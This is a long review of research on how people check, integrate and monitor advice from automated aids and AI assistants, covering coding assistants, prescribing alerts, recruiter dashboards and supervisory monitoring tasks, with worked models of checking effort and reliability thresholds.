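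Programmers spent 22.4% of the average session checking the assistant's suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Activities that exist only because of the assistant took up 51.5% of the session. Besides checking suggestions, these included waiting for them, writing prompts, editing the assistant's output and accepting code to check later.

Measuring only the time between showing an AI suggestion and accepting it would miss much of the work of checking, because some of it happens later. When programmers accepted a suggestion and put off checking it, they spent an average of 3.25 seconds on it before accepting, but 15.21 seconds once Mozannar and colleagues included the later checking. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they checked first. Even when they checked first, they often checked again later,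 which raised the average from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so the study does not show that it doubled the programmers' work. People who write their own code also have to test it and look things up. Seventeen of the 21 programmers thought Copilot had made them faster. Eleven had never used it before, so some of their effort may have gone into learning how it behaved. Reviewing is also different for programmers who now use agents, because they often check whole changes instead of a few lines at a time.

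### Integrating

After reading and checking advice, a person still has to decide how much weight to give it. That decision is hard to time, so researchers measure how much accuracy people lose by combining the advice badly with their own judgment. They calculate how well a perfect combination of person and aid would perform and compare real people's performance with it.

Suppose a security officer and an automated aid both check X-ray images of bags for weapons. Each has a sensitivity, written *d*′, which is the difference between the average evidence of a weapon in bags that contain one and in bags that don't, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If half the bags contain weapons and neither is biased towards one answer, each is right with probability Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. An officer with a *d*′ of 1.5 is right 77% of the time, and an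 aid with a *d*′ of 3 is right 93% of the time.

If their errors are independent and each reports how strong the evidence is, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

*d*′ = √(1.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.35,

which makes it right about 95% of the time. An officer who simply copied the aid would be right 93% of the time. One who tossed a coin to decide whose answer to use would be right 85% of the time. In this example, adding the officer's judgment to the aid's can gain at most two percentage points, but combining them badly can lose eight. If the aid gives only a yes or a no, the best possible result is slightly lower, because the officer can't tell a confident answer from a doubtful one.

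*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people using a 93% reliable aid with seven such models. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) used an aid with a *d*′ of 3 that also displayed a certainty level. People performed close to the least efficient models, and much less efficiently than pairs of people working together. McCarley interpreted this as underuse of the aid. One explanation is that people lean towards the aid's answer, but less than its accuracy justifies.

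People can use an aid inefficiently and still gain from it. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but the 60% aid did not. In other tasks, people using an aid do worse than the aid does alone. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues consistently found this when they reanalysed five experiments in which people compared faces with help from a recognition system.

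These comparisons measure lost accuracy, not effort. A person may score badly because they barely thought about the advice, or because they thought hard and gave it the wrong weight. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used response times as a closer measure of effort. Students decided whether a shape was more like a circle or an ellipse while an aid displayed its answer above the shape. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%. The shape was always in view, so students had nothing to look up.

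The researchers compared how quickly people responded with and without advice. If *F*(*t*) is the share of responses a person has given by time *t*, their measure of efficiency is

*C*(*t*) = ln *F*(*t*) without advice / ln *F*(*t*) with advice.

Suppose a student gives 50% of their responses within 600 milliseconds when working alone and 60% with advice. Then *C* is ln 0.5 / ln 0.6, or about 1.36, and the advice has made them more efficient. If they give only 40% within that time with advice, *C* is about 0.76 and the advice has slowed them down.

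When the advice was right, efficiency did not differ significantly from 1 in either experiment. When it was wrong, efficiency fell below 1 for easy shapes in the first experiment. It also fell in the second, where the reliable and unreliable aids appeared in random order. In that experiment, people responded fastest with no aid, although the reliable aid made them more accurate on difficult shapes.

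Correct advice therefore saved no measurable time, and wrong advice slowed people down. This makes sense if people form their own view anyway and do extra work only when the aid disagrees. But Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students in the first experiment because they got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the reliable aid was wrong. Those students had probably been following the aid, which can be quick, so excluding them may hide some of the time that advice saves.

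### Whether people come out ahead

A person can spend a lot of effort on AI advice and still finish sooner than they would have alone. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested this in three studies with 2,691 participants. They used tasks that people could finish alone in under five minutes, such as adding numbers, correcting a sentence or writing a short product review.

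In the second study, one group predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Another group did the tasks, and the researchers randomly chose who had to use the chatbot. Participants rated effort from 1 to 7 on a version of the NASA-TLX.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time (seconds) | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual time (seconds) | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |
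| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved only 7.5, which was not clearly different from zero. They predicted their speed without AI quite well but badly underestimated how long they would take with it. The result varied a lot between tasks. AI saved about 89 seconds on a five-sentence review but added about 35 seconds to a question about what colour white and black make. On the easier version of each task, AI added ten seconds on average.

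Yu and colleagues divide the time people spent with AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the answer and reading it. They report 48.7 seconds for prompting and 37.6 seconds for processing the response. Those figures add up to the whole average time, so one of them must include the wait. Prompting took longer than processing the response, even though 41% of prompts were copied from the instructions. People who pasted the instructions finished in 66 seconds on average, compared with 102 seconds for those who wrote their own prompts.

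Checking probably took little of this time, because most answers were easy to judge quickly and participants had no personal stake in them. The researchers also left incorrect and poor answers out of the timings, so the averages do not include time lost to mistakes. For work that takes hours, prompting takes a smaller share of the time, and checking may take a much larger one.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run trials with longer tasks. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for which ones they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers had expected it to make them faster. This figure combines the work AI added with the work it saved, so it does not show how much of the extra time went into checking.

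METR (2026) reports a second trial, started in August 2025, in which programmers took less time with AI, unlike in the first trial. The estimated reduction was 18% for ten of the original programmers and 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

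One reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Others did something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

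In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. We would expect this if the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about experienced programmers using early-2025 tools, but we can't infer much from it about programmers now.

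Respondents to a later METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it examined, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between how fast people thought they were working and their actual speed.

### Why ratings and behaviour disagree

Time is an imperfect measure of effort, because tasks that take equally long can differ in difficulty. In Yu and colleagues' second study, people were barely faster with AI but reported less effort. Those reports may be accurate, since pasting a question into a chatbot and waiting for the answer is easier than composing a product review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians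 felt less burdened. Editing a draft could be less tiring than writing from scratch, even if it takes as long.

In Yu and colleagues' other two studies, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 compared with 1.99 in the first study, with a similar difference in the third). But participants in those studies chose whether to use AI, and people who found a task difficult may have been more likely to ask for help. The second study assigned people at random, so it gives better evidence that AI lowered the effort they felt.

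White and colleagues' students reacted more slowly to the buzz when they used the chatbot, but they didn't rate their workload significantly higher. Their reaction times measured attention at particular moments, while their NASA-TLX ratings, given afterwards, covered the whole task, including how frustrating it was. A chatbot can take up attention but make a task less frustrating, which might leave the average rating almost unchanged. The students also filled in the questionnaire after a quiz that they took without AI in both conditions, which may have made a difference harder to detect. With only 20 students, a non-significant result doesn't show that the ratings were equal.

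People can also be right that AI made a task easier without noticing that it removed effort that would have helped them learn. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, had 30 students take notes on short lectures with three kinds of AI help: finished notes, short summaries, or just a transcript. Students preferred the finished notes because they took less effort, but scored lowest on a test after using them. They scored highest after using the summaries, which they had to select and arrange themselves.

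The impression of saving time can also affect whether people use AI again. In Yu and colleagues' third study, participants who had to use AI for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, while those who had done the first two alone chose it for 27.7%. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. All the later tasks were easy, and participants who chose AI took about seven seconds longer than those who did not.

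## What happens when people check less

An aid can save people effort partly because they check less. This does no harm as long as the advice is right. To see what happens when it is wrong, researchers have to record what people look up as well as what they decide. A team at Macquarie University recorded both in an experiment on electronic prescribing and published three papers, on errors (2017), cognitive load (2018) and checking (2019).

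### Warnings about the wrong medicine

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each case included a short history and a list of medicines to order. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to leave it out and order the rest. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three.

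Each student did three cases without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. A correct alert appeared when the student ordered the dangerous medicine. In the cases with incorrect alerts, the system warned about a safe medicine but not about the dangerous one. To get past an alert, the student had to remove the medicine or give a reason for keeping it.

Students could check any medicine in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference, from the order screen or from the alert itself. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they "should always double check", and that they should believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert. For the cases without alerts, the researchers told students the alerts were off and advised them to use the reference.

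Six of the cases were simple, with three medicines and three other facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result. The other three were complex, with eight medicines and nine other facts. In three of the simple cases, the researchers interrupted students as they read the reference and made them calculate a dose.

The table shows how often students made each kind of mistake.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
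|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a particular safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous orders. Students did worse with incorrect alerts than with no alerts, although they all had the means to catch the mistakes and had been told to look for them.

As a rough estimate from these rates, alerts would reduce the number of dangerous orders if they were correct in more than about 41% of cases, assuming students always behaved as they did here. If leaving out a safe medicine is counted as being as bad as a dangerous order, alerts would have to be correct in more than about 67% of cases to do more good than harm. But people would probably follow alerts less once they noticed them failing that often.

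The rates also come from an artificial setting. Every case contained a serious problem, which is far from true of real prescriptions, and no patient could be harmed. The students had little experience of prescribing. Lyell and colleagues say the experiment cannot show how common these errors are in hospitals.

### What students looked up

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed the system's logs of each reference page that students opened in the 720 cases without interruptions. Students opened at least one page in 64.7% of these cases. Thirty-four students used the reference in every case, and 11 never used it.

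The next table is about the page that mattered most, the one on the dangerous medicine.

| | Opened the page | Ordered the medicine after opening it | Ordered the medicine without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 113 of 240 cases (47.1%) | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct alerts | 106 of 240 cases (44.2%) | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Incorrect alerts | 37 of 240 cases (15.4%) | 45.9% | 82.8% |

When alerts were incorrect, students opened this page about a third as often as they did without alerts. They still used the reference, but mostly to look up whatever the alert was about. When a false alert appeared, they opened the page on the safe medicine it named in 48.9% of cases.

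This is understandable given how much work each check takes. A student can check an alert by reading one page. Checking that the system was right to give no warning about the other medicines means reading two more pages in a simple case and seven more in a complex one, with no hint about where to start. When an aid warns about only some things, it is therefore easier to check the warnings it gives than to check whether it missed any.

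The logs also show that when students opened the reference, they spent an average of 34% of their time in it without alerts, 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with incorrect ones. Both reductions from the no-alert average were statistically significant. Students may have read longer with incorrect alerts than with correct ones because they were searching for a problem that wasn't there.

Students spent the smallest share of their time in the reference when the alerts were correct, and they also made the fewest errors then, so reading less was not a mistake in itself. Alerts are partly meant to save this effort. But students could not tell which alerts were correct without doing some of the reading.

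Some of the reduction may come from the experiment's design. The researchers specifically advised students to use the reference in the cases without alerts. Dealing with an alert also takes time, which lowers the share of time spent reading even if a student reads for just as long.

Students also spent a smaller share of their time in the reference when cases were complex (19.5%) than when they were simple (33.6%). The median complex case took 5 minutes 25 seconds and the median simple one 2 minutes 45 seconds, which suggests roughly 63 seconds of reading in a complex case and 55 in a simple one. Students seem to have spread a similar amount of reading over more medicines, spending about 8 seconds on each in complex cases compared with 18 in simple ones.

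### Opening the right page and still getting it wrong

Students often made the wrong choice even after opening the right page. With incorrect alerts, students who opened the page on the dangerous medicine still ordered it in 46% of cases. With false alerts, students who opened the page that contradicted the alert still left out the safe medicine in 46% of cases. The researchers and a pharmacist had checked beforehand that the pages were clear and contained enough information to make the right choice.

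Lyell and colleagues compare this to the "looking-but-not-seeing" that Manzey and colleagues found in fault diagnosis, where people opened the readings they needed but did not take them in. On this account, an aid leads people to pay less attention to the information they use to check it. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, a paper on human oversight of automated decisions, list this as one of three ways that checking fails. People may also gather too little information, or notice that the information contradicts the aid but discount it. Of the three failures, only gathering too little information can show up in a log of opened pages.

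Alerts are not needed to explain many of these failures, because people can open the right page and still miss the problem. When there were no alerts, students who opened the right page still ordered the dangerous medicine in 35% of cases. They had no aid to distract or reassure them, so they must have skimmed the page, misunderstood it or failed to connect it with the patient's history. With incorrect alerts, the rate was about ten percentage points higher, but that rate comes from only 37 cases, too few to rule out chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that alerts make people more likely to miss the problem.

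Students may also have understood a warning and chosen to override it. Some who overrode correct alerts wrote that the dose was the patient's usual one, or named the condition the medicine was meant to treat, but these reasons did not make the medicine safe. When an alert was false, a cautious student might have read the page, found nothing wrong and still left the medicine out, since going without it did no harm in a simulation.

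Students spent less of their time in the reference in cases where they ordered the dangerous medicine (24.7%) than in cases where they didn't (28.4%), a difference of about nine seconds in a four-minute task. The gap was larger for false alerts, at 23.6% for students who followed them and 29.7% for those who did not.

### Does less checking cause the errors?

The researchers decided which alerts each student saw, so we can be fairly confident that the alerts changed what students looked up. But the students chose whether to open a page. Lyell and colleagues think checking less very likely caused more errors, which is plausible because the page contained the answer. However, a student who already suspects a medicine is more likely to open its page, and more likely to leave the medicine out whatever is on the page. More careful students may also read more and, for other reasons, make fewer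 mistakes.

Stable differences between students probably explain only part of this. They accounted for 23% of the variation in the share of time spent reading, so the same student often read much more in one case than in another. In simple cases without alerts, students who opened the right page ordered the dangerous medicine 40.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. In complex cases, the figures were 29.4% and 62.3%.

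A rough calculation from the second table suggests that opening fewer pages explains only part of the harm. In these 240 cases per condition, students ordered the dangerous medicine 47.1% of the time without alerts and 77.1% of the time with incorrect ones, an increase of 30 percentage points. If students had opened the page only as often as they did with incorrect alerts, but had otherwise made errors at the same rates as without alerts, the overall rate would have risen to 54.1%, or seven of the 30 points.

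Most of the remaining increase comes from students who did not open the page. Without alerts, these students still avoided the dangerous medicine in 42.5% of cases, presumably because they knew about the problem or worked it out from the history. With incorrect alerts, they avoided it in only 17.2%. Students may have stopped searching their memory as well as the reference. Making the reference easier to open would not by itself get them to search their memory again.

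Two other explanations are possible. Without alerts, the students who skipped the page may have been mostly those who already knew the answer, while incorrect alerts may have led less knowledgeable students to skip it too. In that case, the calculation understates how much harm came from opening fewer pages. Alternatively, the false alert may have drawn attention away from the real problem. A student who had just removed one medicine might have felt the case was solved. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two kinds of error, because students could make both in each case with incorrect alerts. An experiment that showed the right page to a random half of the students would give a more direct answer.

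### People who made errors reported less load

Lyell and colleagues report that students in the 2018 study who missed the dangerous medicine experienced significantly less cognitive load than those who caught it. Load did not differ between students who followed false alerts and those who did not. The team was testing a common explanation for relying too much on an aid, which is that overloaded people take a shortcut. If that explained the errors, the students who made them should have been under higher load.

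High load is therefore not enough to explain the missed errors. But the result does not show that low load caused them either, since not checking may itself have lowered the load. A student who reads two pages and compares them with the patient's test results will find the case more demanding than one who does not check because the system gave no warning.

People might also skip a check because they expect it to be demanding, and then report low load because they skipped it. To test this, researchers would need to measure how hard people expect a check to be before they decide whether to do it. A rating of the whole task cannot distinguish people who found the case easy from people who skipped part of it.

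*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they became more confident and reported less mental burden, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. If a hospital judged such a tool by how much easier clinicians found their work, some cases in which the tool led to mistakes would count in its favor.

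### Is the answer to reduce load?

Lyell and Coiera have proposed reducing cognitive load to reduce automation bias. They based this on their review of 40 studies, selected from 890 papers published between 1983 and 2015. Only six of the 40 were in health care. The review covered tasks that people could do without the automated aid and in which they could check whether the aid was right.

Lyell and Coiera rated the verification complexity of each task and noted whether people had other tasks to do at the same time.

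According to Hondrich and Ruschemeier, the definition used was the number of steps needed to check the aid's output. A step means acquiring, transforming, interpreting or using information. To check the alert about simvastatin, a doctor might open a drug reference (acquiring), convert the patient's prescription into a daily dose (transforming), work out whether the warning applies at that dose (interpreting) and decide whether the alert is correct (using). A check that needs readings from several instruments has more steps of each kind.

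The review's main finding is that automation bias also occurs in single tasks that are hard to verify. This fits the idea that people skip checks that take a lot of work. But the finding comes from comparing different studies, and most of the single tasks were diagnoses, which differ from monitoring in many ways besides the number of steps. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition, according to the review.

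The prescribing experiment supports the finding about single tasks. Students had nothing else to do and no time limit, and most still followed the incorrect alerts. The experiment gives less support to the idea that reducing load would help. Students found the complex cases significantly more demanding, but they did not make more errors with incorrect alerts. They ordered the dangerous medicine in 75.0% of complex cases and 79.2% of simple ones, and left out the safe medicine in 64.2% and 69.2%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Interruptions made no clear difference either.

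However, this was a weak test. Even without alerts, students ordered the dangerous medicine almost as often in simple cases as in complex ones (45.8% and 48.3%), so the extra medicines did little to make the dangerous one harder to spot. Lyell and colleagues suggest that both kinds of case may already have been complex enough to produce the bias. The interruptions were also mild, because students could see their half-finished order on the screen when they returned and could easily resume it.

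The proposal could also mean either that a hospital gives doctors fewer medicines and interruptions to deal with or that it makes each check shorter. The experiment varied the number of medicines and interruptions and found no benefit from having fewer. It did not vary the work needed to look something up, so it provides little evidence on whether shorter checks would help. According to Hondrich and Ruschemeier, the review found that measures to reduce load were the most effective remedies for automation bias. They give examples of both kinds, such as interfaces that suit the user's training and workplaces with fewer distractions.

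### Telling people to check

It would be easier to tell people that the aid makes mistakes or that the decision is their responsibility. *Check the box!* tested both on 93 people, mostly students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants using an AI dashboard. Its ratings contained three planted errors for each job. Two applicants had high ratings but lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the system had not recognised an academic title.

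The opening screen summarized the ratings. Participants could find the errors only by opening the pages on individual applicants, which linked to more detailed pages about education, abilities and personality. They could also read transcripts of each applicant answering a chatbot's questions about personality. The researchers recorded the time, clicks and pages visited at each level.

A control group received only a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also learned how the system worked and read a warning that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

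In the first task, the group with the warning opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. In the second task, the gap in detailed pages was almost as large but not statistically significant. The group with the warning did open clearly more pages of chatbot transcripts in that task, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.2. But the transcripts could not reveal the planted errors, so some of the extra checking was misdirected.

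People in the third group said they felt more responsible but did not check significantly more than the control group on any measure. The researchers suggest that anyone in an experiment expects someone to judge their work, so the control group may already have felt responsible. They also cite earlier findings that people perform better when they are responsible for how they reach a decision, but not when they are responsible only for its outcome.

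Neither message led to significantly better choices. The group with the warning chose 4.39 suitable applicants out of five in both tasks, while the control group chose 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Participants who checked more did tend to choose better. The number of detailed pages they opened correlated with the number of correct choices they made (0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second).

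The experiment was too small to show that the extra checking was useless. If the correlation in the first task were entirely causal, seven more detailed pages would lead to about 0.25 more correct choices. The actual difference was 0.29, close to that prediction but too small to distinguish from chance with about 30 people in each group. Scores were already above four out of five, which left little room for improvement.

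The warning had a clearer effect on how people scored their own decisions. The group that received it averaged 4.26 out of five, compared with 3.72 in the control group. But two of the four questions behind that score asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings without checking, so the higher score may partly reflect how much they had checked rather than how well they thought they had chosen.

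## Watching automation while doing other work

People who supervise an automated process usually have other work to do at the same time. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) argues that automation can make a whole system perform worse if it only changes the form of the operator's work.

### How often to look

Suppose an analyst is writing a report while a program copies sales records into a database. Occasionally the program starts copying records wrongly and continues until somebody notices. To check it, the analyst has to leave the report, compare the latest records with the originals and then find their place in the report again. Checking more often catches errors before they pile up, but takes more time away from the report.

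Say that faults start at random at an average rate of *λ* per minute, that each minute a fault goes unnoticed creates *k* minutes of repairs, and that each look takes *c* minutes. If the analyst looks every *T* minutes, the looks cost *c*/*T* for each minute the program runs. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average and creates *kT*/2 minutes of repairs. The total cost per minute is therefore

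*c*/*T* + *λkT*/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λk*)).

If the program goes wrong once every 100 minutes on average (*λ* = 0.01), each minute a fault goes unnoticed adds four minutes of repairs, and each look takes two minutes, then the best interval between looks is 10 minutes. Looks and repairs then take an average of 0.20 minutes each, or 0.40 in total, for every minute the program runs. If each look took eight minutes, the best interval would be 20 minutes.

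The best interval would also be 20 minutes if each look still took two minutes but the program failed a quarter as often. Each fault would then go unnoticed for an average of 10 minutes instead of five, so the total time lost to faults would only halve.

A look can also miss a fault. If each look finds it with probability *d*, the analyst needs 1/*d* looks on average. The first comes an average of *T*/2 minutes after the fault starts, and each further look adds *T*, so the average delay is *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) instead of *T*/2. When *d* is 0.5, the average delay for a given interval triples. The best interval then falls from 10 minutes to about 5.8, and the lowest possible loss rises from 0.40 to about 0.69. An analyst who kept looking every 10 minutes would lose 0.80. These figures assume that each look has an independent chance of finding the fault. Someone who misreads the records in the same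 way every time gains nothing by looking more often.

The interval doesn't have to be exact. In the original example, looking every 5 minutes or every 20 gives a loss of 0.50, only a quarter more than looking every 10. Two people can therefore do almost equally well even if one looks much more often than the other.

The formula is only an illustration, because few people know how often a process fails or how much harm each minute of an unnoticed failure does. The rule for a single check compares similar quantities, but in monitoring, the harm also grows the longer a failure goes unnoticed.

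### Theories of when people look

Since at least the 1940s, researchers have studied how people divide their attention between instruments. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders proposed a theory based on the sampling theorem from communications engineering. If the fastest component of a signal completes *W* cycles a second, reconstructing the signal from separate readings takes at least 2*W* readings a second. A dial whose pointer swings at up to 0.48 cycles a second would therefore need 0.96 glances a second.

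*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked at faster dials more often, in close agreement with the theory.

The theory did less well when another five students watched six dials. It required 2.4 glances a second in total, but a line fitted to their results gives about 1.8. They also spread their glances too evenly. They looked at the slowest dial about 0.20 times a second, when 0.06 would have been enough, and at the fastest about 0.47 times a second, half as often as the theory required. One explanation is that people forget what a slow dial showed and look again. Another is that they can see how fast a pointer is moving as well as where it is, which halves the number of glances they need. But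 that doesn't explain why the results for four and six dials differed.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar when any pointer crossed its limit. The glance rates were very close to those Senders had found. Unlike Senders, they could also record what each dial showed when people looked at it. People were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they looked more at fast-moving pointers. So they were not following the fixed timetable that the simplest reading of the theory would suggest.

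Even the effort of a slightly longer eye movement seems to discourage people from looking at the dials that need attention. When the fastest dials were near the middle of the screen, people looked at the fastest one 0.55 times a second and the slowest one 0.13 times. When the fastest dials were in the corners, the rates were 0.43 and 0.25.

Senders's theory leaves out the harm from missing something. Jaime Carbonell added this in the 1960s by treating the instruments as a queue. Looking at one instrument means putting off the others, and the risk of ignoring an instrument grows with the time since the last look. The risk equals the chance that the pointer has crossed its limit times the harm from missing it, and the best policy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk. In 1970, the engineer Thomas Sheridan modeled how often a supervisor should look when looking has a downside.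 The supervisor weighs that downside against the loss from acting on information that is getting out of date. The formula for the analyst is a very simple version of the same idea.

A more recent model by Christopher Wickens and colleagues predicts where people look from four things: how much an instrument stands out, how much effort it takes to look, how often the person expects something to happen there, and how much it matters. The last three correspond roughly to *c*, *λ* and *k*. The first has no counterpart in the formula, because a flashing light can attract attention even when there is no need to look at it.

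These experiments may not apply directly to automation. The dials were all on one screen, and people could probably see a fast pointer from the corner of their eye, but a program that is copying records wrongly may look exactly like one that is copying them correctly. The students also had nothing else to do, and they still caught only about half of the crossings, which came roughly once a second.

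### Missing a failure while busy

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants in a simple flight simulation steered with a joystick and managed the fuel while they supervised an automated system that monitored the engine gauges. The system was supposed to detect and correct malfunctions, and participants had to step in when it missed one.

*Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (2024) describes a more recent version of this set-up, in which 40 students used a joystick to keep a moving circle inside a square, answered radio messages and watched four gauges. When a pointer reached the top or bottom of a gauge, signalling a malfunction, the student pressed one of four keys to correct it. Checking a gauge took only a glance, but the circle needed almost constant attention.

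In the 1993 experiment, the automation's reliability was constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others it switched between those two levels every 10 minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught 33% of the automation's failures, and those with changing reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability changed.

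The formula can explain why people did so well without other work. When they have nothing else to do, they give up almost nothing by looking at the gauges, so the best interval between looks is very short. The formula less easily explains the difference between constant and changing reliability, because the automation failed equally often on average in both. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent. But people who have seen the reliability change also have a good reason to keep looking, since they need to find out whether it is currently high or low.

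The failures in this experiment were also far more frequent than in most real equipment. At the reliability levels used, the automation missed two to seven malfunctions every 10 minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran another experiment in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the people with several tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it happened in the last 10 minutes than in the first 10. People did much better when they had only the gauges to watch, or when they had to monitor the gauges without automation.

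Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, found something similar with newer equipment. For 40 minutes, 73 people supervised three automated search displays that made only two mistakes, one missed target and one false alarm. The missed target was caught by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. As with the prescribing alerts, it is easier to check a warning than to notice that one is missing. Participants who didn't notice a failure came to trust the automation more. As far as they knew, it had worked perfectly, so they had no reason to look more often next time.

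People also seem to be bad at giving more attention to less reliable automation. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. The least reliable display failed six times as often as the most reliable one. If a failure is equally harmful on each display and each look takes the same effort, the formula implies that people should look at the least reliable display √6 (about 2.4) times as often as the most reliable one. Participants divided their attention fairly evenly among the three. They also missed more failures when their workload was higher.

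People may have to watch a display closely to learn how reliable it is. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that busy operators may stop keeping track and rely on their earlier judgment of its reliability. This would save effort in the short term but make them slow to notice if the automation got worse. The paper's experiment gave people only one task, so it doesn't test this suggestion.

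Telling people when to expect automation failures may help them catch those failures. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2023), Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues gave participants in an air traffic simulation different information about how reliable the automation was at different times, although it failed only once. People were more likely to catch the failure if it came when they expected low reliability. The automation lowered their reported workload, but they did no better on the tasks it left to them, so they don't seem to have put the spare effort into those tasks.

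Bowden's experiment is better evidence that people adjust their monitoring sensibly than the 1993 comparison of constant and changing reliability. There was only one failure, so participants could not have learned the difference by watching failures. They changed their behaviour because of what they had been told, and an employer can control what workers are told. But the employer would have to know when the automation was likely to fail, and more reliable automation gives them fewer failures to learn from.

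### How reliable an aid has to be

An automated alarm can spare people from looking at the gauges themselves, but if it is wrong too often, they may do worse with it than without it. In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find how reliable an aid must be to avoid this. They collected 35 results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and fitted a line relating each aid's reliability to how much it helped or harmed performance. The line crossed from harm to help at about 70% reliability.

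An aid's reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload. Wickens and Dixon suggested that busy people choose to depend on an aid, even a bad one, to protect their performance on other tasks. If so, unreliable aids do the most harm to people who have little time to check them.

The 70% figure is approximate because it comes from scattered results on different tasks. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) puts the threshold nearer 75% and notes that people may keep depending on aids below it. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiment, only the more reliable aids helped, which is consistent with a threshold anywhere between 60% and 85%.

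The threshold probably differs between tasks. An aid that is right 70% of the time is more useful to someone who would be right 55% of the time alone than to someone who would be right 95% of the time. The threshold also depends on how easily people can recognise the aid's mistakes, because even a poor aid will do little harm if they can spot every mistake at a glance.

A single reliability percentage can also mislead when faults are rare. Suppose an alarm checks a machine once a minute, and the machine is faulty in 1% of those minutes. An alarm that never sounds is right 99% of the time but useless. Another alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 10% of the minutes when nothing is wrong. It is right only about 90% of the time, yet it lets the operator do other work until it sounds.

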